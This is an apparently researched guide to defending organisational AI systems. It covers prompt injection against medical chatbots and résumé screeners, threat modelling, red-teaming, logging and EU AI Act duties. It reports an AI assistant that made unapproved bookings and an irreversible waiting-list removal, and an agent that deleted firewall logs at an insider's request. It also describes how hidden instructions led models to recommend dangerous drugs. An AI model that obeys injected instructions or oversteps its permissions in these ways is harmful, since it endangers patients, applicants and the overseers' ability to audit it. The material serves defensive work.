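A forecast can still cause harm when people rely on it. CISA gives an invented example in which an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. It lists the risk that wrong predictions could lead the operator to replace equipment too early and waste money. An attacker would more likely want the opposite error, a forecast that hides a developing fault until the generator fails. An operator that copied the example into its own risk assessment would miss this worse outcome.

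### The fallback, and whether it exists

Operators should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. CISA asks them to set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum safe level of AI performance, and to write the steps for bypassing the AI into their incident plans. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so the agencies also advise buyers to negotiate the right to switch it off and to ask whether the equipment can run without a permanent connection to the vendor.

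The fallback depends on staff being able to run the plant without the model, an ability they may lose if they rely on its warnings. The agencies suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading, or what they can see and hear themselves.

Some evidence suggests that manual operation is a weak fallback. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), an industry coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure has passed through two intermediaries, and the coalition uses it to argue for stronger policy. It also doesn't cover fallback to conventional automation, which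 would usually be easier. Still, an operator that plans to switch to manual operation has good reason to test in a drill how long its staff could keep going.

Later guidance has added to the December 2025 principles without replacing them. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and other US departments published a guide to "zero trust" in operational technology, an approach that keeps verifying users and devices already inside the network. The US National Security Agency followed in October with zero-trust guidance for defence systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cites the December document as the joint guidance on AI, and the 2026 advice on agents also refers readers to that document for industrial settings.

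The principles rest on engineering judgement, and CISA describes no real attack on a plant's AI. In the industrial attacks that The IT Nerd reports, intruders use AI rather than attack it, running AI-generated scripts against controllers that are out of date or exposed to the internet. An operator facing that threat gains more from taking its controllers off the internet than from testing its forecasting model. Health care provides better experimental evidence about attacks on AI in a critical service.

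### A tested attack on medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial language models. The 12 scenarios included a pregnant woman with nausea and a patient with a severe cough. In half of the 216 conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some of these instructions adapted to the patient's details, and others included invented studies or guidelines favouring a dangerous drug.

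The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 normal ones. When manipulated, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku 30 times out of 36. In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined attack on three stronger models, using only the scenario where the attacker wants the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five attempts per model is a very small test, and newer models have since replaced these, so the result is weak evidence of how often the attack would work today.

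Five of the researchers, all clinicians, sorted the scenarios by severity and considered whether the outcome could be reversed. The paper reports that 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) succeeded in the most harmful group. But it lists five scenarios in that group, which makes 45 attacks, and the failures it describes suggest that the group's figures were swapped with those of the next group down. The correct figure would then be 42 of 45 (93.3%). Either way, the models resisted attacks hardly more often when the advice could kill or maim.

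A patient may also be unable to detect the attack by questioning the chatbot, because the attacker has already manipulated it. Each simulated patient asked about the safety of the recommendation after receiving it, and in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations (69.4%), the model still made the unsafe recommendation afterwards.

The remaining protection comes from people outside the conversation. A woman advised to take thalidomide would still need a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacist to supply it. But nobody checks a purchase of red ginseng, which the attack promoted successfully in all 45 attempts, including to patients with bleeding or in cancer treatment. The ginseng recommendation could therefore do more harm in practice, even though it is less alarming.

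The study's result is more convincing than its attack route. In the test of the stronger models, Lee, Jun and colleagues assumed malicious code in the patient's browser, but an attacker with that access could simply change the answer on the screen. A compromised plug-in or a poisoned medical document is a more plausible route to the model's prompt. The study also tested general models, without the filters or human checks that a hospital might add. It shows that an adopter can't rely on the model itself to refuse dangerous advice, but it doesn't measure the risk of any particular medical product.

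### An audit of hiring systems

In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit from November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb built a résumé-screening system and tested both the model and the controls around it. They ran the system with four open-weight models, which anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They generated 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to surgeon, so they knew which qualifications each candidate had. Fifteen specialists compared pairs of résumés and agreed with the intended ranking about 80% of the time.

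The researchers tested two ways to change a decision improperly. In one, a staff member without authority asks the system to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist someone, or to exclude a qualified candidate. In the other, an applicant puts instructions in the résumé. The staff test matters because security teams tend to picture attackers as outsiders, but a recruiter who wants to help a friend already has access to the system.

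With only the hiring rules in the prompt, the models followed the unauthorised staff request to shortlist a candidate about 65% of the time. When the researchers added instructions stating what users could and couldn't change, the rate fell to 6%. When they also marked the user's words by replacing the spaces between them with a special character, it fell to about 1%. With these controls in place, three of the four models still always complied when the application identified the user as an authorised administrator.

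Instructions in résumés succeeded up to about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time with the controls, but results varied widely between models. The 96% can't be the average, because only three of the four models often obeyed such instructions when unprotected. For GPT-OSS-120B, a warning that the résumé was untrusted text was enough to stop every attempt. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying even when the warning was combined with marked text. An employer that copied the controls from a successful test and then switched models could lose the protection without noticing.

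Roy and colleagues stress that rules in a prompt only tell the model about permissions, and that the surrounding application must verify who the user is and enforce permissions for actions that matter. An employer could avoid much of the problem by keeping exceptions out of the conversation with the model. An HR manager would record a waiver on a form, and ordinary software would apply it after the model had scored the candidate.

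The audit used artificial résumés and attacks fixed in advance, so an attacker who adjusted the text after each failure might do better. The researchers also didn't study how recruiters used the results. But because they varied one thing at a time on known résumés, the audit shows more clearly than the incident surveys which controls matter.

### What a reviewer can and can't catch

Many organisations rely on a person to check the AI's output, but Roy and colleagues found that attacks can corrupt the reasons a model gives as well as its decisions. In 2,191 comparisons, the model originally decided against what the attacker wanted. Attacks reversed 93 of these decisions, and in all 93 the model's written assessment also gained a new fault, such as recording a missing qualification as present. The assessment gained a new fault in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision didn't change.

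A recruiter who reads only the verdict and the reasons may see a convincing case for the wrong candidate. She can find the fault by checking the résumé for the qualification. In the audit, every successful attack left an error that a careful reviewer could find. Sometimes the reasons contradicted the verdict, which software could flag.

A recruiter who finds an error can't conclude that someone attacked the system, because the models also make such mistakes on their own. When researchers removed required qualifications from résumés and asked the models to check for them, MiniMax-M3 noticed 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. The recruiter should therefore compare the extracted text of the résumé with the page.

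Roy and colleagues write that a reviewer needs the source evidence, a defined checking task and the authority to act on discrepancies. The reviewer also needs time. Suppose the assistant shortlists 30 of 300 applicants. At five minutes each, a recruiter can read the 30 CVs in two and a half hours and would probably notice an applicant who had cheated to get onto the shortlist. Reading the 270 rejected CVs would take more than 22 hours, so usually nobody reads them, and an attack that pushed a good candidate out would go undetected.

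Sampling helps only when there are many errors. If the recruiter reads a random 10% of the rejected CVs, she has a 10% chance of seeing one particular wrongful rejection. If an attack caused five, she has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. She would soon see errors caused by a planted document that distorted hundreds of decisions, but she would probably miss the one caused by a member of staff who used the system to exclude a rival.

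### How rare attacks and constant agreement weaken review

Reviewers also get tired of checking warnings that turn out to be false. In the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied, at most about one in 1,000 contained an explicit hidden instruction. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary résumés. At the rate of one in 1,000, a batch of 10,000 résumés would include ten with an instruction, and the system would flag nearly all of them along with about 100 ordinary ones. Only about 9% of the warnings would be real, and a recruiter who has dismissed ten false warnings in a row may well dismiss the next one too. For the same reason, CISA asks industrial operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults.

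People also follow machine recommendations that they would not have made themselves. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people screening résumés. Having the recruiter judge some CVs before she sees their scores can expose a backdoor, and it also guards against this influence.

Some systems act so quickly that a person watching a dashboard learns of an action only after it has happened. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent can act faster than people can monitor it, and CISA has the same concern about AI that controls equipment directly. Such systems need either a check before the action or ordinary software that blocks any action outside a fixed range.

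### Controls the system can't influence

A safeguard is more reliable if an attacker can't switch it off by misleading the model. In their guidance on agents, the agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to treat an email to a stranger as routine and send it without approval. The agencies also recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to their own logs.

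The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to company computers. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Deleting the logs removes evidence that investigators might need. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

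The same principle applies to the information that a reviewer sees. If a recruiter bases her approval on a summary written by the assistant, an attacker who controls the assistant also controls the summary. The approval screen should instead show the actual recipient, message and attachments, taken directly from the mail software. Similarly, in a plant, a temperature sensor that isn't connected to the AI system gives the operator a reading that an attacker would have to falsify separately.

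A second AI model is only a partly independent check on the first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest using one to check an agent's tasks against policy. For high-stakes actions, they suggest human approval as well as agreement between several agents. The second model offers more protection if it sees only the proposed action, such as "email 200 applicant records to an outside address", and not the hostile document that led to it.

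### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The recruitment assistant falls into this category, but a maintenance forecast that only advises engineers may not, depending on whether safety relies on it.

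Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider is mainly responsible for meeting them. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed, but the general duty should cover it, because an instruction hidden in a CV, for example, changes a system's output by exploiting a weakness. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a provider has to argue that its level of protection is appropriate, and a buyer can ask to see that argument.

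Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for adopters. The table gives those that bear most on attacks.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Connecting a mailbox that the instructions don't allow for could breach the duty |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | The recruiter must be able to overrule a score, and must know enough to do so |
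| Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it | The employer can check its own files, but it has little control over what applicants write |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and authorities if it may present a serious risk | Someone must be able to switch the assistant off and know whom to tell |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they are under the deployer's control | Investigators can trace a bad decision that surfaces months later |
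| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | Applicants learn that there is something to question |

The last duty partly addresses the problem that applicants can't detect an attack. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions with significant effects. Roy and colleagues' results suggest that an employer should check the model's reasons against the CV before passing them on, because they would probably be wrong after a successful attack.

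These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses, including recruitment and critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates start on 2 August 2028. Under the Act's transitional rule, most systems in use before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that buys an assistant in 2026 should therefore write the protection it needs into the contract, since the law may not soon force the supplier to improve the product.

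EU data-protection law already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. These rules may cover an assistant that rejects job applicants without a recruiter's involvement. They may still cover it if a recruiter approves every rejection without opening a CV, because European regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful.

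## How can an organisation find out where its own AI systems are exposed?

An employer can already work out where a stranger could get into its assistant and what they could do there, although the EU's duties for recruitment systems don't start until December 2027. Security specialists call the result a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, where they could get in, why they would do it, and what defences are in place. People who know the job the assistant does can write a useful one without knowing how a language model works.

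An organisation can check its exposure in six steps: list its AI systems, draw what each one reads and does, mark the sources that outsiders can write to, identify the worst action each system could take, remove permissions the task doesn't need, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ETSI's standard requires most of this in some form, and the worst-action step comes from David C. The sequence combines their advice and is not itself a tested method.

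### List the systems

HR will get more complete answers by asking each department which software reads documents, sorts things or drafts text than by asking which AI it uses, because few people count a mail filter as AI and some AI features arrive in software updates. The mail administrator can also list every application with permission to open a mailbox. Staff will leave out their private chatbot accounts if they expect a reprimand, so the employer should tell them in advance that they won't get one.

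An organisation's list of its AI systems might include a recruitment assistant, the communications team's writing assistant, a mail filter, a chatbot that two recruiters use through private accounts, and an invoice-reading feature that the accounting supplier switched on. Each entry should record the system's owner, supplier and model version, and the account it acts under. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent not on it.

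The organisation reviews its recruitment assistant first because that system reads files from strangers and can act on their contents. The writing assistant can do neither, so reviewing it takes only a few minutes.

### Draw what the assistant reads and mark what strangers can write

Developers usually draw a data flow diagram, for which a sheet of paper is enough. It shows outside people and systems, processes, data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them. For each arrow into the assistant, they then need to work out who can write the data that arrives.

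| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it | Can an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| New CVs | Applicants | Yes |
| Replies to its emails | Anyone who has the address | Yes |
| Last year's applications | Past applicants | Yes |
| Applicant database | Recruiters and the assistant, which copies text from CVs | Yes, through the copied text |
| Its own saved notes | The assistant, from whatever it has read | Yes, through the notes |
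| Job descriptions and scoring criteria | HR staff, and an outside agency that helps to write advertisements | Yes, through the agency's account |
| The recruiter's request | The recruiter | Only if she pastes in text from elsewhere |

Only the first three rows are obvious. The assistant fills the database and the notes with text from CVs, although both look internal. The team finds cases like these by following the arrows. If the assistant reads a marked source and writes to a store, the team marks that store and anything that reads from it, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark.

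Here every source has at least a conditional mark, which is common for an assistant that handles outside correspondence. The employer can't rely on keeping hostile text out, so it has to look at what the assistant can do.

### State the worst action and remove what the task doesn't need

David C's rule is to imagine that the attacker can use the system's tools himself. The team then asks whether the job requires each tool.

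| What the assistant can do | Worst use by a hostile applicant | Does the job need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a score | Raise his own score | Yes | Keep |
| Search all applicant records | Collect other people's details | Only the current applicant's record | Limit to one record per task |
| Change any record | Alter or delete rivals' applications | No, ordinary software can store the score | Remove |
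| Email any address | Send details out, or reject the whole shortlist | Only standard invitations | The recruiter sends a template to the address on file |
| Put web links in its answers | Carry data out in a link's address | No | Switch off |
| Save notes for later | Distort other people's scores for months | No | Switch off and clear |

The team should write the worst case as one plain sentence: "An applicant could have the details of everyone in the database sent to an address he chooses." If the employer keeps applications for a year, the database holds the details of 3,600 people. After the changes in the last column, a hostile CV can affect only one score.

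An organisation's list of what its AI systems can do has to cover everything the software allows, which may be more than users expect. In August, ASD (2026) discussed an incident reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant was asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same access by giving the assistant hostile instructions.

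Permissions also need checking each time the system uses them. ASD describes a hypothetical support agent that looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and approves broad access once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on the old approval, and can then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A drawing of the system should therefore include add-ons. ASD recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete and a separate identity for each agent.

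### Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable

An applicant can still inflate his own score with a hidden instruction or a concealed list of skills, which harms whoever loses a place on the shortlist. Suppose the assistant ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter interviews the top 30. If one applicant cheats his way in, the person he displaces is now ranked 31st. If up to five do, the displaced candidates are all ranked between 31st and 35th.

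The recruiter can read those five CVs in 25 minutes, which is quicker and more reliable than sampling the rejected ones at random. This check works because the assistant reads each CV separately and can't change another candidate's score while doing so. It wouldn't find a good candidate whom the model simply misjudged.

ETSI's standard lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk, so they can accept some risk. The employer should record what risk it accepted, who accepted it and which settings the decision depends on. ETSI also requires a new risk review whenever someone adds or changes a setting. If the employer can't accept the remaining risk, it can use a simpler system for the task. For instance, applicants could enter their qualifications in a form, and ordinary software could sort the answers.

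### What ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and ETSI's standard add

A team that relies only on its own knowledge will miss attacks it has never heard of. ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with countermeasures and case studies. The team can go through the marked sources and check which of these techniques apply to each.

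The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a focus on agents and language models. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and a filter separates mature techniques from emerging ones. A small employer could start with the mature ones, though a technique's maturity is weak evidence of whether anyone would use it against that employer.

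ATLAS also helps a team find the steps that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and looked for the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the recruitment assistant, an attacker could get in through a hostile CV, a hostile email reply or a planted note, but would still need a way to send data out to steal the database. Closing the outbound routes therefore does more to protect the database than filtering any one of these inputs.

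The team can use NIST's taxonomy to record an attacker's goals, access and knowledge beside each marked source. An applicant, for example, wants an interview, can submit a file, and knows the job advertisement but not the scoring rules. A recruiter who has left the company may know the scoring rules and still have a working account. Someone at the advertising agency could change the criteria for every applicant. Teams that skip this step tend to consider only skilled hackers.

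ETSI's standard sets out what the organisation itself must do, and it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Developers must manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, such as image reading in a product that only handles text. They must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must tell users. But the clause on threat modelling gives only data poisoning and two attacks on training data as examples, and the standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction. An employer that used those examples as a checklist would miss prompt injection, the main risk to its assistant.

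### A trial of three threat-modelling methods

Researchers have designed formal methods for this work, many of them extensions of STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat, such as tampering and information disclosure. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the few tests of such methods on a real company's system. The researchers screened 337 papers, shortlisted eight and applied three methods at one small or medium-sized firm. The firm's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports, so its exposure resembles the recruitment assistant's.

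The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the threats they found with the 2025 OWASP list of ten risks, nine of which were relevant. Seven members of the firm's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method.

| | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Lists STRIDE threats to data, models, environment and processes | Starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs | Software suggests threats from ATLAS and other catalogues |
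| Relevant OWASP risks covered | 3 of 9, without prompt injection | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Effectiveness: finds important threats | Second | Lowest | Highest |
| Awareness: finds threats the team would have missed | Second | Lowest | Highest |
| Effort of regular use | Similar to ADMIn | Similar to AIaaS | Best rating |
| Finds threats specific to generative AI | Below ThreatFinderAI | Below ThreatFinderAI | Highest |
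| Finds threats from people and organisations | Its lowest rating | Its lowest rating | Its lowest rating |

The exercise revealed threats that even professional developers hadn't considered. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught the leakage of data through cloud services on its own.

The ratings are weaker evidence about which method to choose. All seven people worked on the same system, and none had used the methods, so the effort scores are guesses. They had also read how many OWASP risks each method covered before rating them, which may have influenced their answers. ThreatFinderAI was the only one with its own software, and it covered no more of the OWASP list than ADMIn did. The comparison measures only whether a method covered a category of threat, and nobody attacked the system to see which threats were real.

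None of the methods identified supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency, leaks of the system's instructions, or misinformation, and these gaps matter more for an adopter. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues link excessive agency to the poor ratings for threats from people and organisations. A method that examines inputs and models can miss a manager who connected a mailbox to the system for convenience, or a reviewer who approves everything. Listing every action the system can take and asking who needs it covers part of this gap. The team should also ask who checks each output, and what happens when that person is busy or trusts the system too much.

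The developers wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to the software they already use to track tasks. An employer can apply this by turning each decision in the permissions table into a task with a named owner and a due date.

### Do the general frameworks cover agents?

The AIUC-1 Consortium says that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001 lack technical controls for agents, Help Net Security reported. The consortium promotes its own standard, so it benefits if the existing ones look inadequate. But its examples are specific. It wants checks on the values in tool calls, logs of prompt injection, and tests of whether a fault in one agent spreads to others.

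ASD's May 2026 guidance answers part of this question. It recommends logging prompts and tool calls, restricting agents to an approved list of tools, and running mock attacks on groups of agents. It covers the values in tool calls only in general terms, such as safety policies on the interfaces that agents use. Most of its recommendations also lack clear criteria for whether they have been met. An auditor could confirm that an agent runs under a time-limited credential, but would struggle to decide whether its input checks are "robust". ASD says that the relevant standards are immature.

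NIST is working on something more exact. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that a control overlay is a fully specified set of security controls adapted from a general baseline. The project plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The only draft outline so far covers predictive AI, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, renamed on 20 October 2026 after an executive order changed the official term for AI. The criticism therefore still holds for official, auditable controls, but adopters now have advice on what to do about agents.

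### What a mock attack shows

In a red-team exercise, an organisation commissions people to attack its own system. For the recruitment assistant, testers would work on a copy filled with invented applicants. They would submit CVs, answer its emails and plant documents to achieve a concrete goal, such as extracting one invented applicant's details. If they succeed even once, the employer knows that the system can be attacked in that way.

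Failed attacks show much less about a system's exposure than successful ones. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would survive such a test about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all failing.

Testing relies on the testers' attempts resembling the attacker's. ASD warns that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during a test than in real use, and the same prompt can lead to different actions at different times.

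Passing a test is stronger evidence for the fixed rules around a model than for the model itself. For example, if the mail software is meant to refuse every address that isn't on file, testers can send it forbidden requests directly, as though an attacker had already taken over the model. Ordinary software should give the same answer each time, so a modest number of well-chosen requests can show whether the rule works. An organisation with a small budget should test these rules first.

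### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version and permissions tested. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. Nancy Wang of 1Password told Help Net Security that model updates, prompt changes and new agent configurations should automatically trigger a standard set of attacks, and that experts should then examine only the meaningful differences. Adding a data source or tool to the recruitment assistant should also trigger these attacks. Regular scheduled tests are useful too, because attackers' methods change even when the product doesn't.

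Records of past use can replace some new testing. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an organisation can judge a change to an agent from its existing logs. For example, an organisation may want to block its agent from emailing unknown addresses. If the block ends the session, the log shows what would have happened up to that point, but if the agent may try something else after a refusal, the log can't show the result, because the agent was never refused in the logged session.

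The researchers tested this with an agent that runs commands in an isolated environment. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide on either of two checks that allowed the agent to try again. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved copies of the system led to the same decisions as a live trial and took half as many agent calls. Without a record of when harm occurred, the highest rate of harm they had to allow for rose by up to 2.5 times, because they couldn't tell whether a stop would have come soon enough.

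### What to ask a supplier

An organisation that buys a finished product can't test the model thoroughly and depends on what the supplier discloses. ETSI only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, so a buyer should require this in the contract.

| Question | Good evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the product read and do by default? | A list of permissions, and a demonstration of switching each one off | "It only uses what it needs" |
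| What happens if the model obeys a hidden instruction? | A description of the rules outside the model, with tests that assume a hijacked model | "Our filter stops prompt injection" |
| Who tested it, and how? | The date, version, scope, number of attempts and successes, and a retest of the repairs | A certificate with no scope, or "we passed" |
| Which threats can't you fix? | A written list with advice for customers | "None" |
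| How do you introduce a new model? | Advance notice, a preview, and the option of staying on the old version for a time | "We improve continuously" |
| What can we take from the logs? | A sample export that shows inputs, sources and actions | A picture of a dashboard |

A supplier may reasonably withhold its full security test report, since it could help attackers. A summary from an independent tester, shared under a confidentiality agreement, is a fair substitute. A report that lists several successful attacks and proves the flaws were fixed is better evidence than one that lists none but doesn't state how many attacks the testers tried.

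A firm of 12 people has little power to demand any of this. It can still ask about permissions, switch off what it doesn't need, and test the system with a CV of its own that contains a harmless hidden instruction. If the system follows the instruction, the firm has found a weakness, but it should keep the restrictions whatever the result.

### What to log, and what an early sign looks like

A log should let the employer reconstruct why the system did something. David C recommends recording inputs, outputs and tool calls. The employer also needs to know which documents the assistant retrieved, which notes it read or wrote, and which versions of the model and instructions were in use. ASD also recommends recording changes to identities and privileges. Each entry needs a timestamp, for the reason Zhao and colleagues found. Agent logs can be very long and repetitive, and these would also contain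 whole CVs, so the employer must restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

Failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack, as David C points out. One such sign is the restricted assistant trying to search other people's records while it scores a CV, since scoring never requires that. Ordinary CVs should rarely cause such a request, so an alarm triggered by it should produce far fewer false warnings than a filter that judges every CV by its wording. Other signs are several nearly identical CVs under different names, a link to an unfamiliar site in an answer, or a file whose extracted text is much longer than the text visible on the page.

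None of these signs proves an attack, because a model can also request the wrong tool by mistake. To check, somebody should compare the extracted text with the page and run the same CV again in a test copy of the system. In July, ASD (2026) recommended alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to interrupt the agent while a task is still running.

### What an incident plan must add

ETSI requires operators to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan for their AI systems. An ordinary plan for a stolen password or a virus leaves out several things needed to respond to an attack on AI.

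The plan must set out who may stop the system at any hour and how, since closing the chat window may leave scheduled jobs running. It must also cover how the work will continue while the system is off. At five minutes a CV, reading 300 applications a month takes 25 hours, or a little over an hour each working day, so this employer could manage by hand for a while.

Stopping the assistant leaves its credentials valid, so an attacker who has copied a key can keep using it from elsewhere. The employer must therefore revoke the assistant's access to the mailbox, the database and every other connected service. This is much easier if the assistant has its own account, because revoking a shared one would also lock out the recruiters. Before resetting the system, the employer should save the logs, suspicious files, saved notes and settings, because a reset may destroy evidence.

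The hardest task is to find the past outputs that the attack affected. Suppose someone planted a false note in the folder of scoring criteria, and the employer found it three working weeks later. The assistant scores 14 applications a day, so it produced 210 scores in that time. If the note concerned one of five equally popular vacancies, and the log records which documents went into each prompt, the employer has to check only about 42 scores. Without that record, it has to check all 210. It then follows the arrows on its drawing from the note to the scores, and from the scores to the rejection letters and anything the assistant saved.

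Once the note is gone, a recruiter can reassess these candidates and the employer can write to those it wrongly rejected. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", but a backup made after the note arrived would bring it back, so the team must find out when it arrived. If the fault lies in the supplier's model, only the supplier may know which versions are affected, so the contract should require it to tell the employer.

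The employer can test the plan with a drill. On an ordinary working day, it can announce that an invented CV was malicious and time how long staff take to stop the assistant, revoke its access and list every output the CV could have influenced.

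## What must each role know, and does training work?

A drill tests what staff can do, which a quiz on prompt injection can't. An IT manager may define the attack correctly and still not know that the organisation's AI assistant reads last year's applications. A useful definition of security literacy is therefore the ability to make the AI decisions a role requires without exposing the organisation to attack.

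The recruiter, the developer and the finance director make different decisions about the same assistant, so each needs a different test. The answers in the table assume that the employer has already cut the assistant's permissions.

| Role | Must be able to | Test question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI tools | Tell outside content from their own, and know what the tool can do after reading it | Who wrote the text you just gave it, and what can it do next? | "An applicant wrote it. The assistant can return a score but can't send anything." |
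| Developers who connect models to data and tools | Work out the possible damage before making the connection | What does an attacker gain if the model obeys a hostile document? | "A better score for himself. The model that reads CVs has no tools." |
| Security teams | Detect, stop and trace a misled system | If a CV misled the assistant last Tuesday, how would you find out? | "We'd look for tool calls that scoring never needs, then trace every output that CV could have affected." |
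| Buyers | Establish what a product can do before signing | What can it read and do on the day we switch it on? | "Here is the list, and these are the two functions we want off." |
| Managers who own the risk | Decide which remaining risk to accept | What can still go wrong if every safeguard works? | "An applicant can inflate his score. I accept that because we check the CVs just below the cut-off." |
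| Board members | Know which systems could do serious harm and who is in charge of them | Which of our AI systems could do the most harm, and who can stop it tonight? | "The recruitment assistant. The head of HR owns it, and the IT duty officer can cut its access." |

All six questions are about a particular system, so a person who has only heard of the attacks can't answer them. Weak answers usually describe what someone intended or bought. A developer might say they prompted the model to ignore instructions in CVs, and a buyer might say the supplier has a certificate. Both statements may be true, but the employer still doesn't know what a hostile applicant could do.

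### What each role needs to learn

A recruiter needs to know that a document from a stranger may contain hidden instructions for the chatbot, that those instructions can do more if the chatbot is connected to a mailbox, and whom to tell when an answer looks odd. Staff don't need to learn how to spot the instructions, because they usually can't see them. The recruiter should keep the file, since the security team will need it. Asking the chatbot whether someone has manipulated it is a poor check, because an instruction that changed the first answer can also change the second.

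Developers need the most technical knowledge. David C writes that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well. They should learn first that the model can confuse instructions with data, and then how to limit its actions with ordinary software. A developer who has learned only the first lesson may add a filter and do nothing else.

Security teams already know how to investigate a stolen password, but a misled assistant leaves no suspicious sign-in, so they have to learn to read its tool calls. David C adds that security teams and risk owners must know that some risk of prompt injection remains even with defences in place. A risk owner who doesn't know this may approve connecting the assistant to a mailbox because the company has bought a filter.

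Buyers make some of the most important security decisions, often without realising it. ETSI's standard requires an organisation that works with an outside provider to carry out a due diligence assessment. If the organisation chooses a model or component with poor documentation or security, it must be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier existed. It must also put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with users, so the buyer probably needs to understand the choice well enough to explain it to them.

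A board member needs to know much less about the technology than a developer does, but has more influence over the conditions in which others work. If the board sets a launch date that leaves no time for testing, the developer's knowledge may make no difference. Board members should be able to ask what a project would have to leave out to meet its date, and notice when nobody can answer.

In a firm of 12 people, the owner may be the buyer, the risk owner and the whole security team. The same questions apply, and the owner can ask the supplier for help with the developer's question.

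### What Article 4 of the AI Act requires

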